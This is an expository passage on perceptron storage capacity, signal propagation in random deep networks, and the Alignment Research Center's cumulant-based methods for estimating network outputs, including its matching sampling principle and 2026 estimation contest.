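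Such bounds are rare because for many problems they would also reveal whether a solution exists. A formula without solutions has Z = 0, so an estimate that was always within a fixed factor of Z, however large, would be zero exactly when the formula had no solutions. An efficient algorithm that produced such estimates for all formulas would therefore decide satisfiability, and every problem in NP would have an efficient solution. Guarantees are possible for permanents and ferromagnetic Ising models because it is easy to tell whether Z is zero. In both cases, however, Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair, joined by Eric Vigoda for the permanent, found efficient sampling algorithms that approximate Z as closely as one likes.

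## A test on a neural network: how many patterns a perceptron can store

A heuristic estimate of how many patterns a perceptron can store has now been almost completely proved. Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron in 1958 as a model of a single neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Here, every weight is +1 or −1. A pattern is a list of N random inputs together with a random output sign, and the perceptron stores the pattern if it outputs that sign for those inputs. The capacity is the largest ratio α = M/N at which some choice of weights still stores all M patterns when N is large.

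Requiring a minus sign for a pattern is the same as requiring a plus sign for the pattern with every input reversed, so we can suppose that every sum must be positive. With three weights and the pattern (+1, +1, +1), four of the eight weight settings give a positive sum. Adding (+1, +1, −1) leaves two of them, and adding (+1, −1, +1) leaves only the setting with all weights equal to +1. That setting also stores (−1, +1, +1), so three weights can store at least four patterns if the patterns are compatible.

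The weights correspond to variables and the patterns to clauses, but each pattern involves every weight, so the factor graph is nothing like a tree. The cavity method instead relies on each interaction between a weight and a pattern being weak, as in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

### Three estimates of the capacity

The crude estimate assumes that each pattern independently rules out half the weight settings, which leaves 2^(N−M) settings on average. This average tends to zero as N grows if M/N, the number of patterns per weight, is fixed above 1. As with random formulas, the average is exact, so the capacity is provably at most 1 pattern per weight.

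Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida made the replica symmetric (RS) calculation in 1988. A cavity argument gives the same equations. Let m_i be the average of weight i over all solutions, and let q be the average of m_i² over the weights. Two random solutions then agree on a fraction (1 + q)/2 of the weights.

Suppose we add a pattern. Its sum, divided by √N, varies from one solution to another like a Gaussian with mean H and variance 1 − q. The fraction of solutions that already store the new pattern is Φ(H/√(1 − q)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x. H varies from one random pattern to another as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance q.

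Now suppose we add a weight. It changes the sum of every pattern slightly, and each pattern responds by favouring +1 or −1 a little. The size of this push depends on

F(H) = the derivative of ln Φ(H/√(1 − q)) with respect to H,

which is large when few solutions store the pattern. The αN pushes have random signs, so they add up to a Gaussian field with variance r, and the two unknowns satisfy

r = α · E[F(√q z)²] and q = E[tanh²(√r z)],

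where z is a standard Gaussian. The entropy density follows from them:

E[ln(2 cosh(√r z))] − r(1 − q)/2 + α · E[ln Φ(z√(q/(1 − q)))].

The table gives the solution at four densities. The third column is the typical (geometric mean) share of solutions that remain when one more pattern is added, and the last column is the logarithm of the average number of solutions, divided by N.

| Patterns per weight | q | Share kept by the next pattern | RS entropy density | Crude estimate |
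|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.314 | 0.347 |
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0 |

A new pattern always keeps half the solutions on average. But as q grows, the solutions point more in a common direction, so a random pattern removes few of them if it agrees with that direction and most of them if it doesn't. The fractions that remain after each pattern multiply, so the patterns that remove most of the solutions affect the final count more than those that remove few. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, a typical instance has about 10^14 times fewer solutions than the average over instances.

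The RS equations still have a solution well beyond the density where the entropy becomes negative. Multiplying the equation for r by (1 − q)² shows where this solution disappears. As q approaches 1, the right-hand side tends to α/2, while the left-hand side, r(1 − q)², cannot exceed 2/π. The equations therefore have no solution once α reaches 4/π (about 1.273). *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) proves that there is exactly one solution below this density and none above it, and that the RS entropy tends to minus infinity as the density approaches it.

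Taking 4/π as the capacity is natural because the same reasoning gives the right answer for a perceptron with continuous weights. Its solutions fill a region of a sphere that shrinks to a point exactly when q reaches 1. The equation for the weights becomes r(1 − q)² = q, so r(1 − q)² tends to 1 instead of 2/π as q approaches 1, and q reaches 1 at α = 2. Thomas Cover found this value geometrically in 1965. With 1,000 continuous weights, the probability of storing all the patterns is about 99% for 1,900 patterns, exactly 50% for 2,000 and about 1.5% for 2,100. Repeated halving gives no bound here, since a volume can be halved forever without reaching zero.

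With weights of ±1, the smallest possible solution set is a single setting, so the solutions can run out before q reaches 1. The value 4/π cannot be right, because for 1,000 weights and 1,273 patterns the average number of solutions is 2^(−273), or about 10^−82.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, put the capacity at about 0.833, where the RS entropy reaches zero. They use an unusual form of one-step replica symmetry breaking in which each cluster has zero entropy density. If every cluster is a single solution, the sum of the m-th powers of the cluster sizes is the same for every m, and counting clusters is the same as counting solutions. The RS entropy stays correct until it reaches zero, where no clusters remain. In random k-SAT, by contrast, the last clusters still contain exponentially many solutions when they disappear, so the entropy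 is positive at the threshold.

The stability test would not have revealed the error in 4/π at this point. Ding and Sun (2018) show in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* that small errors in q shrink under the equations at densities around 0.833, a condition they describe as essentially the de Almeida-Thouless condition for this model. Here the entropy turns negative before the instability appears, whereas in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model the instability appears long before the entropy turns negative.

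### The proofs and their numerical conditions

For continuous weights, Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the RS prediction in 2003. The weight settings that store a given pattern form a half-space. The solutions are the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex, so they cannot split into separate clusters. This argument fails when the weights are restricted to the corners of a cube.

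Progress on binary weights was slow. Around 1998, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and independently Michel Talagrand, proved that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1, with an upper bound of 0.996. Altschuler and Tikhomirov's *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (2024) lowered the upper bound to 0.847 by completing an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined.

As in random 3-SAT, the second-moment method fails here because rare instances whose solutions lean unusually strongly in one direction dominate the averages.

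Ding and Sun remove this effect by estimating the direction first. They run a message-passing iteration on the patterns for a fixed number of steps, with the Onsager correction for each weight's influence on itself, to approximate the averages m_i. They then apply the second-moment method with these results held fixed, counting only solutions with the expected overlaps with the estimates. Because the iteration depends on the patterns only through certain linear combinations of their entries, the remaining randomness stays Gaussian and the moments can be calculated.

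The remaining step is to maximize over a single number λ, which measures how similar two solutions are beyond the direction they share. It is 0 for unrelated pairs and 1 for identical pairs. Ding and Sun prove that for every α below the predicted capacity, the probability that a solution exists stays bounded away from zero as N grows, provided that an explicit function of λ is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. They checked this condition numerically, but without guaranteed error bounds on the integration. In the 2025 journal version, the theorem still depends on this condition.

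Separate results show that the change from storable to unstorable is sharp, which strengthens the positive probability to a probability that tends to 1. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) proves sharpness for patterns with entries of ±1, and Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun later proved it for a broad class of other distributions.

The upper bound needs a different approach, because proving that no solutions exist means ruling out all of them, not only the well-behaved ones. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, reverses the order of the construction by first choosing the average position of the solutions and then drawing patterns for which that position satisfies the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations. These equations are linear in the pattern entries, so the patterns remain Gaussian, and computing the average number of solutions reduces to maximizing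 over two numbers.

The difficult step is to show that an event very unlikely for the artificial patterns is also very unlikely for ordinary ones. To do this, Huang proves that for ordinary patterns the equations have essentially one solution with the predicted distribution of values. His upper bound matches the prediction if an explicit function of two variables is never positive, and plots suggested that this condition holds.

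*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) reports a computer-assisted proof of both conditions. The programs use ball arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed error bound through every calculation, to check that the functions have the required sign on thousands of small cells. Huang's function is exactly zero at its maximum, so checking signs cannot work near that point. There, the proof instead shows that the function curves downwards along every line leaving the maximum. Together with the earlier theorems, this puts the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

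This last step is recent and deserves some caution. Shmalo notes that the result has not been peer reviewed or independently reproduced. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work under his supervision. Cross-checks caught two errors, a faulty integration rule and a wrong sign in a formula. Ball arithmetic could not have caught either, since it guarantees only the arithmetic, not the formulas. If the verification fails, the best unconditional upper bound is 0.847, and the proven lower bound is far below 0.833.

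Less has been proved about the number of solutions than about whether they exist. As in k-SAT, the RS formula for this number has been proved only at low density. Talagrand proved it first, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues later proved it by another route and for more general models in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*.

Nakajima points out that the capacity also applies to a layer of perceptrons. Suppose L output neurons read the same N inputs, each with its own weights and its own random labels. The probability that at least one neuron fails to store its labels is at most L times the probability for a single neuron. Below the capacity, the single-neuron probability falls exponentially in N, so a layer with a million outputs has the same capacity per neuron when N is large.

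### Isolated solutions

Krauth and Mézard's calculation implies that typical solutions are far apart. Later calculations by Haiping Huang, Yoshiyuki Kabashima and K. Y. Michael Wong made this more precise. They predict that at every density above zero, a typical solution has no other solution within δN weight changes, where δ > 0 depends on the density.

A rough count shows why. Suppose a perceptron has 1,001 weights and must store 500 patterns, with every weight and pattern entry equal to ±1. Each pattern's weighted sum is then odd, and a solution makes all 500 sums positive. About one positive sum in twenty equals 1, so about 25 patterns have the smallest possible margin. Flipping one weight moves every sum up or down by 2, so the result is still a solution only if all 25 of these sums move up, which has a probability of about one in 33 million. With only 1,001 weights to flip, the chance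 that at least one flip gives another solution is about 3 in 100,000.

Changing more weights at once does no better, as long as the number changed, k, is a small enough fraction of N. Changing k weights moves the sums by order √k, which puts a share of the patterns proportional to √(k/N) at risk. The probability that every pattern stays stored falls like e^(−c√(kN)), where c is a constant, and the number of ways to choose the k weights grows too slowly to offset this.

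Nothing similar can happen in random k-SAT at low density, where a variable appears in a few clauses and some variables appear in none. The variables that appear in no clause can change freely, so every cluster contains exponentially many solutions.

The calculation with 25 narrow margins is about a planted solution, because it fixes the weights first and then draws patterns that they store. It is easy to prove that a planted solution is isolated. The obvious way to extend this result to a typical solution of ordinary patterns requires planting to be quiet, and in this perceptron it isn't. Every pattern is slightly biased towards the planted weights, and summing all the patterns reveals the bias.

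In 2019, Benjamin Aubin, Will Perkins and Lenka Zdeborová introduced a variant that avoids this problem. In the symmetric perceptron, the sum must lie between −κ√N and κ√N instead of being positive. The opposite of any solution is also a solution, so the solutions have no common direction, and the crude estimate gives the correct capacity. For κ = 1, 68.3% of the settings satisfy a random pattern, and the capacity is −ln 2/ln 0.683, or about 1.82.

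Two groups proved that typical solutions of the symmetric perceptron are isolated at every density below its capacity. Perkins and Changji Xu added the patterns one at a time and showed that the logarithm of the number of solutions stays within order ln N of the logarithm of the average number. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly found the limiting distribution of the number of solutions divided by its average, and deduced that planting is quiet.

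*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) also proves isolation for the original perceptron, at every density and without needing to know the capacity. The proof replaces the fixed number of patterns with a Poisson-distributed random number, which makes the numbers of patterns that rule out different sets of weight settings independent of one another. Each added pattern can only remove solutions, so it makes a nearby second solution less likely but makes each remaining solution a larger share of the total. Because these two effects are opposite, a standard correlation inequality bounds the share of solutions that have a close neighbour, without any need to control fluctuations in the total number of solutions. This share is at most e^(−c√N), except with probability at most e^(−c√N).

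### The solutions that algorithms find

Learning algorithms can succeed even though the isolation of solutions suggests that learning should be hard. In experiments since 2006, message-passing methods have stored roughly 0.7 patterns per weight, more than 80% of the capacity. At low densities, some efficient algorithms are also proven to work. Isolation suggests difficulty because a program that changes a few weights at a time has no nearby solutions to guide it, and Huang and Kabashima attributed the difficulty of learning with binary weights to this.

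Carlo Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2015. Besides the isolated solutions, there are rare regions where many solutions lie close together, and the algorithms end up there. The standard calculation misses these regions because it counts every solution equally. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, a typical instance has about 10^136 solutions. Only about 10^85 settings differ from a given one in at most 50 weights, so even if all of them were solutions, a region of that size would hold less than one part in 10^50 of the total.

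To find the dense regions, Baldassi and colleagues applied the replica method to a distribution in which the probability of a weight setting grows with the number of solutions near it. A similar choice, between weighting clusters equally and weighting them by size, led to the revision of the clustering threshold in 3-SAT. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) studies the same regions with a different mathematical technique.

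Part of this explanation has now been proved. In 2022 Abbe, Li and Sly showed that at low densities a cluster of solutions, connected by single weight changes, stretches almost all the way across the space of settings, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. They also proved that in the symmetric perceptron this cluster contains an exponentially small fraction of the solutions. In the original perceptron, every member of such a cluster has a close neighbour, so by Gong and Li's theorem the cluster holds at most a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions.

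An algorithm is stable if a slight change in the patterns moves its output only a small distance. Gong, Brice Huang, Li and Mark Sellke proved that a stable algorithm almost never outputs an isolated solution, because a slight change in the patterns can destroy such a solution, and the nearest replacement is then far away. Gong and Li combine this with their own theorem and conclude that, at any density where a stable algorithm reliably solves the perceptron with Gaussian patterns, that algorithm finds atypical solutions.

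The highest density at which efficient algorithms work is still unknown. They may stop working at the density where the well-connected regions disappear, but nobody has proved this, and it can't be inferred from the number 0.833.

The distinction also affects how a trained network responds to errors in its weights. In a typical solution, changing almost any single weight makes the perceptron misclassify a stored pattern. In a dense region, many nearby weight settings still store every pattern. The RS or Krauth–Mézard calculation gives the correct capacity, but someone who used it to predict how a trained perceptron responds to small weight errors would expect it to fail at once, and would probably be wrong. The calculation describes a solution drawn at random from all solutions, which is not how training finds one.

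## Estimating the outputs of a deep network with random weights

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to every entry. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width is n, and the depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. Before training, the weights are typically independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ²/n.

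Assuming independence works better for an MLP with random weights than for a spin glass. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, each coupling acts in both directions, so the cavity method has to remove each spin's effect on its own neighbours. In an MLP, values flow only from input to output, and each layer's weights are drawn independently of the values in earlier layers.

### Signal propagation

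Fix an input and let the weights be random. A neuron receives z, the sum of the previous layer's outputs multiplied by its own row of weights. Once we know those outputs, z is exactly Gaussian with mean 0, and its variance is σ² times the average squared output. Neurons in the same layer use different rows, so their z's are independent. If the previous layer's z's had variance q, ReLU keeps half of each distribution and the average squared output is q/2. The variance therefore follows

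q_next = (σ²/2) · q.

After 50 layers, the variance falls to 0.5% of its starting value if σ² = 1.8 and grows by a factor of 117 if σ² = 2.2. The critical value σ² = 2 keeps the variance constant and is the standard choice for ReLU networks.

Two inputs passed through the same network give each neuron a pair of Gaussian values. If their correlation is c, the correlation in the next layer is

c_next = [√(1 − c²) + c · (π − arccos c)] / π.

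Two unrelated inputs have c = 0, and one layer raises this to 1/π, or 0.318, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so share a positive mean. The next three layers raise it to 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681. After ten layers the correlation is 0.87, and it approaches 1 as depth increases. A very deep ReLU network of this kind therefore gives almost the same output, up to scale, for every input.

With tanh in place of ReLU, the equations are those of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. If q is now the average squared output, it settles where q = E[tanh²(σ√q z)], which is the replica symmetric (RS) equation with β = σ. Each layer multiplies the mean squared difference between two similar inputs by σ² · E[(1 − tanh²(σ√q z))²], the factor from the stability test. This factor is above 1 at σ = 2, so similar inputs drift apart, a regime that Ben Poole and colleagues described as chaotic in 2016. A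 factor above 1 shows that the RS solution is wrong for the spin glass, but the calculation stays right for the network because fresh weights at each layer keep the independence assumption true, so the differences really do grow.

The one approximate step in the variance recursion is replacing the average squared output of n neurons with its expected value. For ReLU this average has a relative variance of 5/n, and the errors of successive layers multiply, so the logarithm of q has a variance of about 5L/n. At width 256, q is typically off by a factor of about 1.3 with four layers and about 2.2 with 32 layers. All neurons in a layer share this error, so they are not quite independent, and a large value at one neuron is evidence that the others are large in magnitude too. The accuracy of independence estimates for wide networks therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width.

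### Using the same weights twice

Training needs gradients, which measure how the output changes when earlier values change. Backpropagation computes them from the output backwards, using the transposes of the same weight matrices. The values from the forward pass already depend on those matrices, so the weights are no longer fresh random draws when backpropagation reuses them.

The gradient independence assumption treats the backward pass as if it used new random weights instead of those from the forward pass. For ReLU, each backward step then multiplies the mean squared gradient by σ²/2, so σ² = 2 preserves the scale of gradients as well as values. In 2017, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues used the assumption to predict how deep a trainable network can be.

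Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers, which began in 2019, show when the assumption is safe. Yang writes the forward and backward passes as a list of matrix multiplications and functions applied entry by entry. He proves that as the width grows, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws from a distribution determined by the earlier steps. When a matrix and its transpose both appear, his rule adds a correction that plays the same role as the Onsager term. The correction vanishes if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all the other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. Ordinary MLPs at initialization meet these conditions.

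The gradient independence assumption fails for a network whose output is the plain sum of its last layer, because the output weights all equal 1. With one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons, σ² = 2 and an input x whose entries have typical size 1, the output is about 0.564n. Without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, and for any function with this property, multiplying each input entry by its gradient entry and summing gives the output. For n = 1,000 that sum must be about 564, but under the assumption it would be a random number with mean 0 and a typical size of only 32. The true gradient contains an extra term 0.564x that the assumption leaves out, so the mean square of the gradient's entries is 1.32 instead of 1. If the output weights have random signs, the output has a typical size of 32 and the contradiction disappears.

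### The average output of one network

Signal propagation predicts a mean output of 0 for a random network, since output weights are as likely to be negative as positive. A particular network's mean output over Gaussian inputs is almost never 0, and researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) pose the problem of estimating it from the network's actual weights.

With one hidden layer, the mean output can be computed exactly. Each hidden neuron receives a Gaussian z whose standard deviation is the length of its row of weights, and the mean of ReLU(z) is that length divided by √(2π). The mean output is the sum of these means, each multiplied by its output weight. With more layers, the later z's are no longer exactly Gaussian or independent over the inputs.

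The correlation map gives the size of the mean, because the square of a network's mean output equals the average product of its outputs on two independent inputs. At σ² = 2 and input variance 1, the mean squared output is 2, and after four hidden layers the correlation between outputs on two such inputs is typically 0.681. The squared mean is then 2 × 0.681 = 1.36, which leaves a variance of 0.64 across inputs. Averaging the outputs on N sampled inputs therefore estimates the mean with a mean squared error of 0.64/N.

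### Cumulant propagation

Christiano and colleagues proposed the approach that ARC now uses on this problem in 2022, for circuits built from sums and products. It carries a list of cumulants through the calculation. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, that of a pair is their covariance, and the cumulant of three variables is whatever their means and covariances leave unexplained:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]·Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]·Cov(X,Z) + E[Z]·Cov(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

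Sums are easy because the cumulants of a sum are sums of cumulants. Products mix cumulants of different orders, so the list of cumulants to track would grow without limit. The method therefore sets those it does not track to zero, which applies the presumption of independence to correlations of every order.

For example, suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent fair bits and a circuit computes (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3). Multiplying the means of the two halves gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The halves share x2 and have covariance 1/16, and adding this gives the exact mean, 1/8.

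Christiano and colleagues found that the estimator can give probabilities below 0 or above 1, and this happens even with one roll of a die. Let X, Y and Z be 1 when the result is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Each has mean 1/3 and each pair has covariance −1/9. If we leave out the third-order cumulant, the estimated probability that all three equal 1 is 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27, and the estimated probability that at least one is 0 is 29/27. The true values are 0 and 1. No distribution over 0/1 values has these means and covariances with a third cumulant of zero, just as BP's tables on a loop can agree with one another without matching any distribution. The estimator also lacks one of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues ask for, because it gives a negative estimate for a quantity that is provably nonnegative.

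### Cumulants in a wide network

Dropping high-order cumulants is easier to justify in a wide random network. Each z is a sum of n small terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian, and a Gaussian's cumulants above second order are all zero. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, and third-order cumulants are about 1/n.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to some order K. With K = 2, it works as follows:

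1. Start with the input's mean vector μ, which is 0, and its covariance matrix Σ, which is the identity.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights W, which turns μ into Wμ and Σ into WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each z as Gaussian with its current mean μ and standard deviation s. With t = μ/s and g(t) the standard Gaussian density, the mean after ReLU is μΦ(t) + s·g(t). Compute the variance after ReLU from a similar formula.
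4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by Φ(t) for both of them, that is, by the probabilities that they are active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, multiply by the output weights and return μ.

Like BP, the algorithm passes summaries of distributions from one part of the system to the next, but it makes one pass instead of searching for a fixed point. It never runs the network on an input.

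Step 4 is only the leading term of a series in powers of the covariance. The remaining terms are small for two different neurons, because their covariance is small, but not for a neuron's own variance, whatever the width. For a ReLU neuron with mean 0, the leading term gives a variance of 0.25s², while the correct value is 0.341s², so step 3 computes variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one for odd K, the error stopped shrinking as the width grew. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the new results to such details rather than to the general idea from 2022.

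The mean squared error is of order 1/n^K, where n is the network's width. The K = 1 version tracks the means and one average variance, and takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The K = 2 version takes about as much as 3.5n runs, or 900 at width 256. Storing all third-order cumulants would take n³ numbers, but a compact form needs only about n². Using such forms for K of 3 or more reduces computing time by a factor of n.

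Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of fixed depth and width n, their method reaches a squared error of ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The result holds when ε² is no larger than order 1/n². For a width of 1,000 and a target squared error of 10^−6, that is about 10^9 operations instead of 10^12, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they can extend it.

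### Tests against sampling

The evidence for ReLU is experimental. Wu and colleagues tested widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4, using five random networks for each setting. They took about 17 billion samples per network as the ground truth. At width 256, the best versions compared with sampling at equal numbers of arithmetic operations as follows:

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
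|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | smaller at low K, larger at K = 4 |

Spreading the sample points evenly over the input space, a standard improvement on random sampling, reduced the error by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with tanh or GELU activations (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) behaved much like ReLU networks.

The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and in their tests the error grew roughly like L^K. Sampling error does not grow with depth. The method also does poorly on narrow networks, where the cumulants it drops are no longer small and tracking more orders can make the estimate worse. It is unknown whether any method of this kind can match sampling when depth grows along with width, or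 when width is fixed and the required error goes to zero.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations, which favors the new method. In running time, the current code still beat sampling at two hidden layers but often did worse at greater depth. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small share of the operations, which they implemented inefficiently.

A network of width 8 was also trained to imitate a random network of width 16 by gradient descent on the estimated error. This worked, though slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Sampling errors in ordinary training differ from step to step and partly cancel, but the cumulant estimate has a consistent bias that can build up. The method is also accurate only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

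### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest on rare events, so Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that tests whether z exceeds 3, and estimated the probability that it does. The networks had width 256 and three ReLU layers before the threshold. With K = 3, the method took as many operations as an estimate from 5,695 samples.

Suppose the true probability is one in a million. With 5,695 samples, the estimate is 0 in 99.4% of cases and at least 176 times too high in the rest. Its root mean squared error is about 13 times the true probability, which is worse than always answering 0. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. It did better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Beyond that point, no method clearly beat answering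 0.

The third-order cumulants matter more for tail probabilities than for the mean. A Gaussian exceeds its mean by three standard deviations with probability 0.00135. Adding a skewness of 0.1, a small departure from symmetry, raises the estimate to 0.00194. Wu and colleagues found that fitting a Gaussian to sampled values of z did worse than their method, mostly because a Gaussian leaves out this skewness. But the same correction gives a negative probability when the skewness is below about −0.23, so the flaw from 2022 remains.

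### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture that deductive estimates can always keep up with sampling has a more precise form, the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center states it for a family of programs M with parameters θ, which take a context c and an input x. For each family there should be one estimator, and for any θ there should be an explanation of θ's structure, about as long as θ at most, with which the estimator meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

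- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of M.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output over inputs, which is the error of averaging 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the structure of M.

The context is there to keep the explanation from just containing the answer. When the context is random, there are too many answers to write down, so the explanation has to describe something that holds across them. In a random MLP, the weights are the context and θ is empty. Random weights have no structure to describe, so no explanation is needed.

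ARC supports the principle by arguing that a gap between a deductive estimate and the truth must come either from structure, which the explanation can describe, or from chance in a limited number of cases, which the estimator can check one by one. For example, suppose a program's output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, and is otherwise random. An estimator that knows this, and has time to check 512 of the 1,024 possible cases, can use the exact results for those and assume 50% for the rest. Its squared error is about a quarter of that of 512 random samples. The gain is modest because most of the uncertainty here is chance, which is why ARC asks for estimators that match sampling rather than always beat it by a wide margin.

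The principle is a conjecture. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another as accurately by reasoning about the programs and the rules as by playing matches. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the principle can't yet be proved or refuted as stated. ARC has results only for particular random systems. It expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, because they reuse one weight matrix at every step.

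### Products of random functions

Several counting problems have a simpler form than a deep network. For example, each clause of a formula is a function that equals 1 when an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula is the average of the product of these functions. The Alignment Research Center estimates such averages with methods it calls deduction–projection estimators. These multiply in one function at a time (deduction) and simplify the result after each step (projection), because the exact product would soon become too large to store.

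For 3-SAT, write true as +1 and false as −1. The clause "x1 or x2 or x3" is then the polynomial

7/8 + (x1 + x2 + x3)/8 − (x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3)/8 + x1x2x3/8.

We can multiply this by the polynomial for "x1 or x4 or x5" and average over all assignments. The constants contribute 49/64, and keeping only those at each step gives the crude estimate of 24.5 solutions among the 32 assignments. The product of the two x1/8 terms contributes another 1/64, because x1² is always 1, and this brings the count to the exact value, 25. Keeping a few more terms recovers the correlation that we found in the cavity calculation by removing x1.

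With many clauses, the estimator can keep only some of the terms. A term matters only if the remaining clauses contain something that multiplies with it to give a constant. The remaining clauses are random, but their distribution is known, so ARC can calculate in advance which kinds of terms tend to matter most. This favours products of few variables, because later clauses are unlikely to reproduce a product of many variables.

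The same approach estimates the share of directions that lie on the positive side of all k random planes, which is the perceptron problem from the previous section with continuous weights. For two planes whose normal vectors have correlation 0.1, the share is 0.26594. Assuming independence gives 0.25, and using a first-degree polynomial for each plane gives 0.26592. For larger problems in n dimensions, ARC uses polynomials of the highest degree d for which n^d is at most 1/ε². With 100 dimensions and the time for a million samples, d is 3. ARC has no general solution when the planes come from a distribution that favours some directions.

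As with random 3-SAT, ARC reports roughly matching or beating sampling for random planes. For permanents, the result depends on the matrix entries. If they are +1 or −1 at random, the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, and the average of the n! terms has a mean square of 1/n!. Always answering 0 is therefore as good as averaging n! samples, so matching sampling is trivial. If the entries are 0 or 1, the terms are correlated, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling. The Bethe permanent does not solve this, because its guarantee limits its ratio to the true value, not its squared error per unit of computing time.

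### Two standards for counting solutions

BP and ARC's 3-SAT estimator both estimate how many solutions a formula has, but with different goals. The cavity method is used to find the typical value of ln Z/n as n grows. An error of 0.01 is small on this scale, but with 1,000 variables it changes the estimated number of solutions by a factor of about 22,000. ARC's estimator is meant to achieve a small squared error in the fraction of assignments that are solutions, averaged over formulas, for a given computing budget.

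At a fixed clause density, the second target can be very easy to hit. For 100 variables and 300 clauses, the average fraction is the 4 × 10^−18 found earlier. A million samples give a mean squared error of about 4 × 10^−24, while always answering 0 gives about 2 × 10^−34. An estimator can therefore match sampling here and give no information about the exponent, which is all the cavity method is meant to estimate.

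Matching sampling is a real test when sampling has a fair chance of finding solutions. With a million samples, that means at most about 100 clauses, regardless of the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, the density is then at most about 0.1, and most clauses belong to small trees. BP is exact on trees, so it should also do well in this range.

The two standards also give different default answers. In the earlier example where one formula in 1,000 has all the solutions, the constant estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average, 1,000, while the typical count is 0. Rare formulas with many solutions dominate the mean squared error just as they dominate the average, and the cavity method takes logarithms to prevent this. A method can get the entropy density right and still have a large squared error, or have a small squared error and still fail to locate the satisfiability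 threshold.

### An open contest

To extend its results to deeper networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest in May 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average outputs of its last layer. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that ARC's own methods break down as depth grows. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it.

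AIcrowd ranks programs by mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they use, with a set minimum for that share. The network sizes and budgets come from that page and from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth/width | Budget in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
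| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | about 33,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 65,000 |

Phase 1 was difficult for cumulant methods because a ratio of 1/8 makes the conjectured error large. Phase 2 has the same ratio as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100, but its depth increases the computation needed for third-order cumulants. By the operation counts in their paper, the published K = 3 algorithm exceeds the budget in both phases.

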